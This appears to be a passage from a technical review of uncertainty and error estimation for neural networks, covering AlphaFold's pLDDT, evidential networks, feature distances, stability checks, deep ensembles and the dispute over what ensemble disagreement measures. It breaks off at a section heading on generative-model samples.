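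In regression, most errors are small, so a second model trained to predict the first model's error can do well by always predicting a small one. Fugetta, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Decoding the Micromagnetic Hamiltonian from Magnetic Fingerprints*, with networks that infer the properties of magnetic materials from measurements. They trained the second network on the rank of each error instead of its size, with 0 for the smallest and 1 for the largest. Ranks are spread evenly, so the network can no longer do well by always predicting a low one. They then used the list of errors on validation data to convert each predicted rank back into a size.

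Wang, Wang and Zhan (2026), in *CondUQ*, use the second model to sort inputs into groups. They train it so that the errors within each group roughly follow a bell curve, then measure each group's spread on a large held-out set. For satellite positioning, they group inputs by each satellite's height above the horizon and its signal strength. Every estimate is therefore based on many observed errors, but the method treats all cases in a group alike. Wang and colleagues leave inputs outside the range of the collected data for future work.

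There is only weak evidence that a second model finds a classifier's errors better than softmax confidence does. *MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) reports gains that are mostly between one and two percentage points of accuracy at a given acceptance rate, but some of its numbers are impossible. Its CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 64.1% of test images. If a user accepts 70% of the images, accuracy among these can't exceed 64.1/70, or about 91.6%, even if every correctly classified image is accepted. The paper gives 92.5% for the second model combined with softmax confidence, and other entries for all three datasets also exceed the limits calculated this way.

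### AlphaFold's pLDDT

The most widely used learned error estimate is pLDDT, a confidence score from 0 to 100 that AlphaFold outputs for each amino acid in a protein. AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. By convention, a score of 90 or above means very high confidence, 70 to 90 high, 50 to 70 low, and below 50 very low.

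The score predicts the result of the local distance difference test (LDDT), which requires the true structure. According to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*, the test takes pairs of atoms less than 15 ångströms apart in the true structure and checks whether the predicted structure keeps each distance to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The LDDT result is the percentage of distances preserved, averaged over the four tolerances. During training, a part of the network called the confidence head learned to predict this result for proteins whose structures were known from experiments.

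Such predictions can be good on ordinary proteins. *SimpleFold* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual LDDT for another structure model with the same kind of score. Tests since 2025 have focused on structures that are wrong despite a high score.

Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*, shuffled the sequence of a repetitive stretch of a human protein into a meaningless one. AlphaFold 2's average confidence score (pLDDT) rose from 77.6 to 90.3. They then made 78 artificial proteins, each by repeating a random sequence ten times. AlphaFold 2 predicted that 32 of them would form β-solenoids, which are regular coils of flat strands, and 16 of these predictions had an average pLDDT above 80.

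Nobody has determined the real structures of these invented proteins, so the evidence against the predictions is indirect. Some of the predicted structures stack negatively charged amino acids in their core, where they would repel one another. Of the 32 coils, 20 scored lower than any of seven real β-solenoids on a standard plausibility check, and 16 of those 20 had a pLDDT above 70. AlphaFold 3 produced more coils from the same sequences, 44 in all, but generally with lower confidence, and only two had a pLDDT above 80.

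Sarti and Cazals (2026), in *Fold or flop*, looked for similar failures in natural proteins. They built a second score from how densely the amino acids are packed and applied it to AlphaFold 2's 23,393 predictions for human proteins. In 15.8% of the predictions, at least a tenth of the amino acids had a pLDDT of 70 or more but looked implausible by the packing score. Most of these amino acids were in long, bent helices. The 15.8% measures disagreement between the two scores, and Sarti and Cazals say they can't measure the accuracy of their own score because their labels are flawed.

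They attribute the failures to pLDDT being a local measure. A long helix can have normal distances within every 15-ångström neighbourhood and still be impossible as a whole. AlphaFold has a separate score, the predicted aligned error, for how the larger parts of a protein are arranged.

Confidence scores can also be too low. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* identifies low-confidence stretches that experiments later showed to be mostly correct. A score trained on one kind of error may be uninformative about another. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) tested how well AlphaFold 3 predicts the deformation that a mutation causes and found the predictions no more accurate where pLDDT was high.

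### Evidential networks

Evidential networks try to get model uncertainty as well as data uncertainty from one pass through one network. The regression version described by Lightning UQ Box has four outputs. One is the prediction $\gamma$. Another, $\nu$, acts like a count of imaginary earlier observations that support the prediction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the scatter of outcomes around it. The library computes the two kinds of uncertainty as

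$$u_{\text{data}}=\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}},\qquad u_{\text{model}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\nu}}$$

The original loss is the negative log-probability of the observed value plus a penalty term. That probability comes from a bell-like curve with heavy tails, the Student t-distribution. The curve is centred on $\gamma$, its tails depend on $\alpha$, and its squared width is

$$\frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha}$$

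Four outputs therefore determine only three properties of the curve, and different values of $\nu$ and $\beta$ can produce the same curve. For example, when $\alpha=2$, $\nu=1$ and $\beta=1$, the squared width is 1, and the data uncertainty and model uncertainty are both 1. With the same $\alpha$ but $\nu=100$ and $\beta=1.98$, the squared width is still 1, but the data uncertainty is 1.41 and the model uncertainty is 0.1. Every possible observation has the same probability in both cases, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Which pair of values the model outputs depends on the penalty term and the course of training.

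Lightning UQ Box uses a revised loss because of "several drawbacks" of the original:

$$L=\ln\sigma^2+(1+\lambda\nu)\frac{(y-\gamma)^2}{\sigma^2},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{\beta}{\nu}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant that the developer chooses. This doesn't settle the matter either, because with $\sigma^2$ held fixed, the loss keeps falling as $\nu$ shrinks towards zero, however many similar examples the network has seen.

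The total spread from an evidential network can still be a reasonable uncertainty score, as it is for a network that outputs a mean and variance. But the division of that spread into two kinds of uncertainty lacks support, and that division is the reason for choosing an evidential network.

### Distances in feature space

The earlier layers of a classifier compute a list of numbers, called features, from the input and pass them to the last layer. Inputs that the network treats alike have similar features. A developer can store the features of the training examples and use the distance from a new input to its nearest stored neighbours as an uncertainty score.

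Mahalanobis distance compares the input with the centre of a class instead, and takes into account how far the class normally spreads in each direction:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(h-m_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-m_c)}$$

where $h$ is the feature vector of the input, $m_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records the spread. If a class has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a point 5 units from the centre is ordinary in the first direction and far out in the second.

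A Gaussian-process output layer builds distance into the model. A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples, using a similarity function $k$, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{var}(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^\top(K+\tau^2I)^{-1}k_x$$

where $k_x$ contains the similarities between $x$ and each training example, $K$ those among the training examples, and $\tau^2$ is the noise. With a single noiseless training example at distance $d$ and the similarity $e^{-d^2/2}$, this becomes $1-e^{-d^2}$. The variance is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. Far from all the data it returns to its starting value, which a mean-variance network has no reason to do.

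The exact calculation takes time that grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so large models use approximations. The variance also depends on the earlier layers. If they give a kettle the same features as a cat, the prediction for the kettle will have a small variance. SNGP, one of the versions in Lightning UQ Box, therefore limits how much each layer can stretch distances.

All these scores measure how unfamiliar an input is, not how likely the prediction is to be wrong. The variance formula doesn't use the training labels, so a photograph halfway between "wolf" and "husky" may get a low uncertainty score if it lies among hundreds of training photographs, half of each kind. As a result, distances can be very poor at detecting errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested them on shifted versions of ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes.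 With one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance had an error AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while softmax confidence had 0.85.

### What a distance can add to softmax confidence

Distance might still help as a supplement to softmax confidence, which reduces all of a model's features to one number. ViT-B/16, for example, has 768 features. For any given input, a small change to them affects the confidence only if it has a component in one particular direction. The other 767 directions could contain signs of an error that the confidence doesn't reflect.

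Shin and Kim found that most distances add little information that softmax confidence lacks. Training arranges the features so that the classes lie far apart, and an ordinary distance mostly measures where an input lies between them, which softmax confidence already measures. In one comparison, they replaced the distance to all training examples with the distance to examples of the predicted class. This raised the error AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax confidence.

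Their method, CANARY, removes the redundant part first:

1. It collects the features of the training images that the classifier got right and finds the 512 directions in which they vary most, which mainly separate the classes.
2. It subtracts those directions from every feature vector. For ViT-B/16 this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
3. For a new image, it measures the distance from the image's residual to the 100th-nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
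4. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, $s_r$ and $s_m$, by comparison with correctly classified validation images. A low percentile means an unusually large distance or an unusually low confidence.
5. It combines them as $w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r$, with the weight $w$ that ranks errors best on ordinary validation images.

A photograph that the classifier confidently labels a dog gets a lower score if its residuals, or leftover features, are unlike those of the dogs it classified correctly. Counting neighbours avoids assuming a distribution for the residuals, which is close to normal in some networks and heavy-tailed in others. Comparing the photograph with its predicted class matters most on natural shifts. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often misclassify, comparing with all training images made ViT-B/16's ranking worse.

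Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 shifted datasets each: 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, ImageNet-A, and a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. CANARY's excess AURC matched or beat that of softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 tests. Its error AUROC was as good or better in 379 tests and at most 0.0002 lower in the rest. The table gives the average error AUROC over the 77 datasets for three of the networks.

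| Network | Softmax confidence | CANARY | Mahalanobis distance alone | Nearest-neighbour distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.4231 | 0.4939 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.8070 | 0.5251 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.7756 | 0.6837 |

The gains are consistent but small. For EfficientNet-B4, the AUGRC fell from 0.1553 to 0.1533, which means a user would accept two fewer wrong predictions per 1,000 images, averaged over acceptance rates. For ViT-B/16, the difference is 0.2 per 1,000.

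The count of 382 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly all the tests are corruptions of the same validation images and so are far from independent. The weight on softmax confidence is between 0.70 and 0.95, which limits how much the combined score can differ from it. Still, several competing methods did much worse than softmax confidence on some networks, and one lost 0.44 of error AUROC in its worst case.

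CANARY's gain is larger when softmax confidence is worse at ranking errors. Shin and Kim tested this on two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The version whose confidence ranked errors better on ordinary images gained 0.08 percentage points, and the other gained 0.42. A developer can therefore guess from ordinary validation data whether CANARY is worth adding. CANARY needs about 0.6 GB of memory and 50 microseconds per image. It can't detect an input whose features are entirely typical of the wrong class, because such an input leaves nothing unusual in the residual.

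Gogulapati's ShiftGuard experiment shows that adding a distance can also make error detection worse. Gogulapati measured the distance from an image's features to the centre of the predicted class, after rescaling each feature to the same spread. This distance alone had an error AUROC of 0.822. Logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum of scores to predict the probability of an error, reached 0.9235 with softmax confidence and entropy as inputs. Adding the distance lowered this to 0.8814. Resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for the drop.

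Redundancy alone can't explain this, since a redundant signal would leave the ranking unchanged. Gogulapati suggests, without having tested it, that the way the scores were combined caused the problem. Most correct predictions have confidences very close to 1, so even a modest weight on a noisy distance is enough to change their order. Consistent with this, errors rose from 8 to 34 among the most trusted half of predictions, but only from 282 to 286 among the most trusted 90%. Logistic regression is also fitted to give accurate probabilities, and adding the distance slightly improved expected calibration error, from 0.026 to 0.019.

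The two results are compatible. Gogulapati used the full feature space, where Shin and Kim would expect little new information, and tested only unshifted images, where their gains were smallest. CANARY also tunes its weight $w$ for ranking and can reduce to softmax confidence by setting $w$ to 1. ShiftGuard covers only one training run of one network, so it is weak evidence about distances in general, but it is a good reason to check the error AUROC on held-out data before and after adding any signal.

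### Stability under small changes to the input

A prediction that changes when someone rotates the photograph by two degrees seems less trustworthy than one that stays the same. Kalita and Singh tested this idea with six mild changes: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages two numbers, the share of changes that leave the label the same and 1 minus the average change in confidence. Computing the score takes seven passes through the network instead of one, and they measured a slowdown of 8 to 15 times.

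On ordinary images, the consistency score ranked predictions worse than softmax confidence did, despite the extra work. Its error AUROC was 0.819 across the 16 combinations of network and dataset, against 0.876 for softmax confidence. On the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, it was 0.904 against 0.920.

Kalita and Singh explain this with a short proof. For the label to change, the top logit has to fall and another has to rise until they meet, so together they must cover the margin $\gamma$. If $\Delta$ is the vector of changes in all the logits, this is possible only when

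$$\gamma\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

Whether a label changes thus depends on the margin, which is already in the original output, and on how far the logits move. Stability can add information only if wrong predictions' logits move differently from those of right predictions with the same original output. Among ordinary images with similar margins, the size of the movement hardly distinguished wrong predictions from right ones (AUROC 0.515, where 0.5 is chance).

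The results are different when the input is corrupted. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in error AUROC. The score did best when blurring was the only transformation used to compute it, with 0.878 against 0.753. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring was probably caused by the noise. On images that were already blurred, however, the consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin, so a user has to know which kind of corruption is present to choose between them.

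Learning when to rely on consistency requires labelled examples of the same kind of shift. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. On noisy images, this raised the error AUROC by 0.13 when the training data included the same type of noise, by 0.067 when it included other types of noise, and by 0.002 when it included only corruptions other than noise.

Consistency also helps detect errors caused by adversarial attacks, in which someone computes a tiny change to an image that makes the classifier confidently wrong. On a mixture of clean and attacked images, the consistency score ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.87, while softmax confidence scored 0.32. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can look for changes that give a stable wrong answer. In a test on four networks, most images altered this way looked more stable than clean ones, but only 6%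 of these attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% of attacks that ignored the check.

Stable errors also occur without an attacker. On a dataset of retinal scans, the networks with pretrained features were right only 57% to 66% of the time, yet more than 90% of the small changes did not alter their labels. One cause was that the training set contained few scans of drusen, which are deposits under the retina. A typical network recognised 12% of drusen scans, and its wrong labels for the rest were as stable as its other labels.

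## Estimating error from disagreement among models

A trained network is one of many that would have fitted its training examples about equally well. Starting from different random weights, or using the examples in a different order, would have produced a slightly different network and changed some of its predictions. The methods in this section train several such networks and use the disagreement among their predictions for an input to estimate model uncertainty.

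The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian begins with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the model's parameters $\theta$ before any data arrive. Multiplying the prior by the probability that each parameter setting gives to the data $D$ produces the posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

The prediction is then an average over all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. Suppose someone fits a straight line to five measurements at $x=1,2,3,4,5$, each with noise of standard deviation 1. Many lines fit these points reasonably well. With a flat prior, the variance of the line's height at $x$ is

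$$\frac15+\frac{(x-3)^2}{10}$$

The predictions of the plausible lines have a standard deviation of 0.45 at $x=3$ and 3.2 at $x=13$. This spread is small near the data and grows away from them, as an estimate of model uncertainty should.

### Four approximations and their costs

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a network with millions of weights, so developers approximate it.

A variational network replaces each weight with a bell curve, so training has to find a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. If $q$ is the distribution made up of these curves, training maximizes

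$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln p(D\mid\theta)\right]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term rewards fitting the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p$. To make a prediction, the developer draws a set of weights from $q$, runs the network with them, and repeats this several times. Most versions treat the weights as independent, although in the true posterior an increase in one weight can often be offset by a decrease in another.

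Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step to limit overfitting. Developers normally disable it for predictions, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time. How much the outputs vary depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

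The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and measures how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights. If a small change in a weight raises the loss steeply, the data determine that weight well. For a single weight, the posterior variance is 1 divided by the curvature of the loss, so a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1. For many weights, the curvature is a matrix, and its inverse $\Sigma$ is the covariance of a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The variance of a prediction is then roughly $g^\top\Sigma g$, where $g$ contains the slope of the prediction with respect to each weight. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) interprets the method as replacing the network with a linear model near its solution. With a million weights, the matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, so developers simplify it or apply the method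 only to the last layer.

A deep ensemble is the simplest of the four methods. The developer trains the same architecture, usually five or ten times, with different random seeds and averages the predictions. The trained models end up at different solutions, whereas the Laplace approximation and variational networks usually cover the area around a single solution.

| Method | Training | Each prediction |
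|---|---|---|
| Variational network | One run with about twice as many parameters | One pass per draw of the weights |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One ordinary run | One pass per random choice of units |
| Laplace approximation | One ordinary run, then the curvature | One pass and its slopes, or one pass per draw |
| Deep ensemble of $M$ networks | $M$ ordinary runs | $M$ passes, with $M$ networks to store |

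Training a large model five times is often too expensive. A cheaper option is to train one network part of the way and then let several copies continue separately. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much disagreement this loses compared with fully separate training. If the copies share the first $b$ of $T$ units of training, the lost share is about

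$$0.857\left(\frac bT\right)^{0.445}$$

Branching halfway through training reduces the disagreement among models by 63%. Branching with a tenth of the training left would reduce it by about 82%, though this figure is extrapolated beyond the tested range. Ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen network, had a quarter to half as much disagreement as full copies branched at the same point.

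### Splitting the total in two

For a classifier with $M$ members, the total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction $\bar p$. It splits into the average entropy of the members and a remainder, which measures their disagreement:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+\text{disagreement}$$

Suppose one member of an ensemble gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes and another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Their average prediction is 0.5 for each class, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.325 nats, and the difference, 0.368 nats, is the disagreement. If both members had given 0.5 to each class, the entropy of the average would also be 0.693 nats, but the disagreement would be zero. In the usual interpretation, the members' average entropy is data uncertainty and the disagreement is model uncertainty. Knowing which member was right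 would reduce the uncertainty in the first case but not in the second.

The matching formula for regression uses variances. If member $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

If two ensemble members predict lump diameters of 12 and 16 mm, each with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the average of their variances and the variance of their means are both 4 mm². The total variance is 8 mm², which gives a standard deviation of about 2.8 mm.

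For finding errors, the total is the natural first choice, because a prediction can be wrong for either reason.

### How well these scores find errors

Datta, Sakib and Paul (2026), in *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification*, built a classifier that sorts locations in a Colorado watershed into 29 kinds of vegetation and ground cover. They applied Monte Carlo dropout to its neural network and used total entropy as the uncertainty score. On the test locations, the mean entropy was 1.79 nats for the 146 wrong predictions and 1.51 for the 224 right ones. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap heavily.

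Datta and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-10}$ for this difference. Their test compares every wrong prediction with every right one, as the error AUROC does, so the p-value can be converted into an error AUROC of about 0.69. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but almost a third of the pairs are in the wrong order. These figures apply only to the neural network, which was right 60.5% of the time, and not to the complete classifier, which relies mostly on decision trees and was right 80% of the time. The researchers report no comparison with softmax confidence from a single pass, so it is unclear what the repeated passes added.

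A graph neural network treats a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and repeatedly updates each atom's features using those of its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) compared single networks of this kind with ensembles of five on two molecular tasks. One was to predict an electronic energy gap using 5% of QM9, a standard collection of small molecules. The other, MolHIV, was to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV.

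| Task | Measure | Single network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 energy gap | Typical error (RMSE) | 0.384 | 0.362 |
| QM9 energy gap | Log loss | 0.833 | 0.803 |
| QM9 energy gap | Calibration error | 0.568 | 0.595 |
| MolHIV | Accuracy | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| MolHIV | Log loss | 0.115 | 0.112 |
| MolHIV | Calibration error | 0.057 | 0.054 |

The improvement in log loss on QM9 means that the ensemble gave the true values about 3% more probability than a single network did. Vieira and colleagues put the usual gain in computer vision at about 20%. They also combined the ensemble's averaged prediction with the variance from one randomly chosen member, and the log loss on QM9 was nearly the same as for the full ensemble. The gain on QM9 therefore came almost entirely from slightly better predictions rather than better error estimates.

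The members hardly disagreed, even though their weights differed. Vieira and colleagues prove a limit on disagreement for tasks where the model predicts a value for each point in a network, such as traffic speeds on a road map. Graph networks give neighbouring points similar predictions, and the members all fit the same labelled points, so their predictions can't differ much at the points in between. The proof doesn't cover predictions for whole molecules. Log loss and calibration error don't measure how well disagreement ranks predictions by error, so even small disagreements might still have ranked them usefully.

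Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, measured ranking. They trained ensembles of ten networks to predict molecular energies, with each network outputting a mean and a variance. Accurate energies take a lot of computation, so they had only 5,000 of them, along with 50,000 less accurate ones that take less computation. They trained some ensembles on the accurate energies alone and others on the less accurate energies first.

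When training used only the accurate energies, disagreement ranked errors worse than the average predicted variance on all four test sets. Each network already outputs a variance, so a developer who used disagreement alone would have trained ten networks and got a worse score. After training first on the energies that take less computation, disagreement did at least as well as the average variance on three of the four test sets, and nearly as well as the total.

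On arrangements of atoms with higher energies than those in training, the ranking improved, but the calibration error of the total rose about fourfold without the quickly computed energies and sevenfold with them. This was mainly because the average variance was too small. It had shrunk along with the errors on the training molecules, and on unfamiliar ones it was 10 to 100 times smaller than the squared errors. The disagreement between members made up for part of this gap.

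### Errors that every member makes

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all members share. For predictions $f_1,\dots,f_M$ with average $\bar f$, and a true value $y$,

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-y)^2=(\bar f-y)^2+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-\bar f)^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of the members. The last term is their disagreement, which doesn't depend on $y$. Suppose three members predict diameters of 12, 14 and 16 mm. Their disagreement is 2.7 whatever the true diameter is. If the true diameter is 14 mm, the disagreement accounts for all of the average squared error. If it is 24 mm, the average squared error is 102.7, and 100 of that comes from the error the members share.

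Shared errors are common because the members have the same architecture and training data. Five networks trained only on furry cats may all confidently label a hairless cat as a dog. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive a similar formula for log loss. They call the part of the loss that averaging removes "visible" and the reducible loss that remains after averaging "invisible".

To make shared errors less likely, an ensemble can vary more than the random seed. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning*, recommend ensembles of different architectures to capture uncertainty about which architecture is suitable. For language models, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares answers from different model families, because slightly altered copies of one model would mostly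 agree with it even when it is wrong. Models trained on similar data can still share errors that come from that data.

Another idea is to reward disagreement during training. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that more diversity reduces the ensemble's loss only if each member stays as good as before. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested such a reward on small language models, disagreement rose at every model size, but the members got worse, which largely cancelled the benefit. The added disagreement came mostly from errors that the reward had caused.

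### What happens in large models

In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' language models, disagreement fell by between 17% and 37% for every tenfold increase in parameters, depending on the model family. The part of the avoidable loss that disagreement does not reveal fell faster, by between 32% and 53%. Ensembles of this kind therefore disagree less when their models are larger, but their disagreement accounts for a larger share of the loss that a better model could avoid. The size of that increase is uncertain because calculating it requires an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid.

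Large ensembles are also hard to justify on accuracy alone. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles with a single model that had the same total number of parameters. The single model usually had the lower loss, though the gap narrowed with size.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) compared disagreement with total entropy instead, using deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout for image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters. Disagreement fell to about 20% of total entropy in the largest networks. This doesn't conflict with the language-model result, because total entropy also includes uncertainty that no model could avoid.

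Part of the fall is a mathematical side effect of confidence. Suppose four of five members are certain of one class and the fifth gives another class a probability of 10%. Their average entropy is 0.065 and their disagreement is 0.033. Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two classes and five members, disagreement can't make up a larger share of the same total entropy. So if the averaged prediction of five members gives one of two classes 98% or more, their average entropy is larger than their disagreement, whatever the reason for the confidence. Adding members loosens this limit. If 49 of fifty members were certain of one class and the last were certain of the other, the total entropy would be the same as in the first example, but all of it would be disagreement.

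Disagreement among $M$ models also can't exceed $\ln M$ nats (1.61 for five models), however unfamiliar the input is. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) point out in the position paper *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* that different degrees of unfamiliarity may therefore produce similar scores.

Disagreement and average entropy often carry much the same information. Aldomà and colleagues tested an ensemble of five networks and found that disagreement rose steadily with average entropy. They also cite a benchmark that found strong correlations between the two across many methods. Christensen and colleagues left three classes out of training and used each measure to detect images from those classes. Average entropy often did better, even though the networks had never seen such images, which should have favored disagreement.

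### The dispute over what disagreement measures

In the position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that methods based on disagreement miss large parts of model uncertainty. Their first argument concerns bias, the error that remains after averaging over all the networks that different seeds and training samples could produce. Bias can arise because the architecture is too simple, but they say the more important cause in modern networks is regularization, which is any restriction that keeps a network from fitting noise. Regularization also keeps the network from fitting fine detail when there are too few examples.

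They demonstrate this with a curve that oscillates quickly on the left with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, all members of a deep ensemble fit nearly the same oversimplified curve, so they hardly disagree. They also output a large variance there, even though the data have almost no noise, because a network learns its variance from its errors. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 mm and the prediction is systematically off by 3 mm, the best variance is $1^2+3^2=10$ mm². The ensemble counts all of this as data uncertainty, although a better-fitted network would remove nine tenths of it.

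This distorts the split more than the total. The total gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2 mm, which is a fair estimate of how far off the prediction will be and so is useful for deciding whether to trust it. But someone using the split to decide whether to collect more data would wrongly conclude that more data would not help. The total is only safe to use if the errors on the training data resemble those on new inputs, which they did not in Tolloso and colleagues' molecular networks.

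Jiménez and colleagues also argue that because the members of a deep ensemble share the same training data, their disagreement reflects only the random seed and not how the prediction would change with a different sample of training data. To measure both effects, they drew 20 training sets from the known curve and trained ten networks on each. The spread across these 200 networks was larger than the disagreement within an ordinary ensemble of ten, and larger than the estimates from every other method they tested. They recommend treating such estimates as a lower bound on model uncertainty and checking for bias separately on held-out data.

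Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, agree that deep ensembles capture only the effect of the seed, but they find that this effect is larger than that of the training sample. They imitated new training samples by randomly reweighting the existing examples. For CIFAR-10, they made 25 reweighted versions of the training set and trained 25 networks on each.

| Dataset | Training examples | Effect of the training sample, as a share of the seed's effect |
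|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 11% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 30% |
| AG News articles | 120,000 | 37% |
| ISIC skin lesions | 900 | 66% |

The disagreement of an ordinary ensemble closely matched the seed's effect, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles approximate most of the Bayesian quantity. The skin-lesion result suggests caution with small datasets, because the part the ensemble missed there was two thirds as large as the part it captured. Jiménez and colleagues respond that reweighting can't introduce examples the dataset lacks, and that in their own tests, ensembles trained on resampled data still underestimated the spread. Jain and Bates's theory also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters matches the truth exactly, so it doesn't address the argument about bias.

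Young objects to using the seed's effect at all, because it depends on how the developer trains the network. In a linear model with more weights than the data can determine, the disagreement comes from the random starting weights. Doubling the magnitude of these weights quadruples the variance between members without changing the data or what can be learned from them. If training instead pushes every member to the same solution, disagreement falls to zero even where the data don't determine the answer.

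Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, offers a more constructive reply, which he describes as complementary to the position paper. He accepts that bias prevents a complete estimate but proposes a test of whether the reported disagreement is accurate in a more limited sense. For a yes-or-no question, the test gathers all cases in which the members give the same set of probabilities and checks whether the average probability matches the observed frequency of "yes". Suppose two members give 0.9 and 0.1 in each of 1,000 cases. If 500 answers are "yes", the ensemble passes, and the variance between the members, 0.16, equals the average squared distance between their probabilities and the observed frequency of 0.5. If 900 are "yes", the ensemble fails, and the average squared distance is 0.32, twice the variance.

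An ensemble can pass this test and still be biased on individual cases. For example, the answer might be certainly "yes" for 500 of the 1,000 cases and certainly "no" for the other 500, with no member able to tell the two groups apart.

Hoarau also proves that if an ensemble passes for every set of probabilities, the disagreement contains no information about the outcome beyond the average probability. So for yes-or-no questions, adding disagreement to the averaged confidence can't improve the ranking of such an ensemble's predictions by their chance of being wrong. If disagreement improves the ranking on held-out cases, the averaged probabilities must be miscalibrated for some levels of disagreement.

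## Estimating error from the samples of a conditional generative model

A conditional generative model can return many different outputs for the same input, so their spread is an obvious uncertainty score. Unlike the disagreement of an ensemble, this score requires only one trained network. Developers now use such models even where each input has one right answer, for example to forecast temperatures.

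### How noise becomes a sample

The two main techniques, diffusion and flow matching, turn random noise into an output in many small steps. During training, a diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to real outputs. To draw a sample, it removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

Flow matching uses velocities instead. Each training step takes an input $c$ with its true output $x_1$, draws some noise $x_0$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise and the output:

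$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and $c$ and learns to output $x_1-x_0$, the velocity that would carry the noise to the true output in a straight line. To predict the output for a new input, the program draws fresh noise and follows the network's velocities from $t=0$ to $t=1$, often in 100 steps or more. The input stays the same, so samples differ because they start from different noise.

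Many combinations of noise and output pass through the same point $x_t$. Because the training loss is the squared error, the network learns the average of their velocities. In theory, a network that learned these averages perfectly would sample from the true distribution of outputs for each input. If a scan leaves no doubt that a lump is 14 mm across, the ideal velocity is $(14-x_t)/(1-t)$, and every sample ends at exactly 14 mm. If the scan leaves the diameter uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the samples also have a standard deviation of 2 mm.

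### Reading an estimate from the samples

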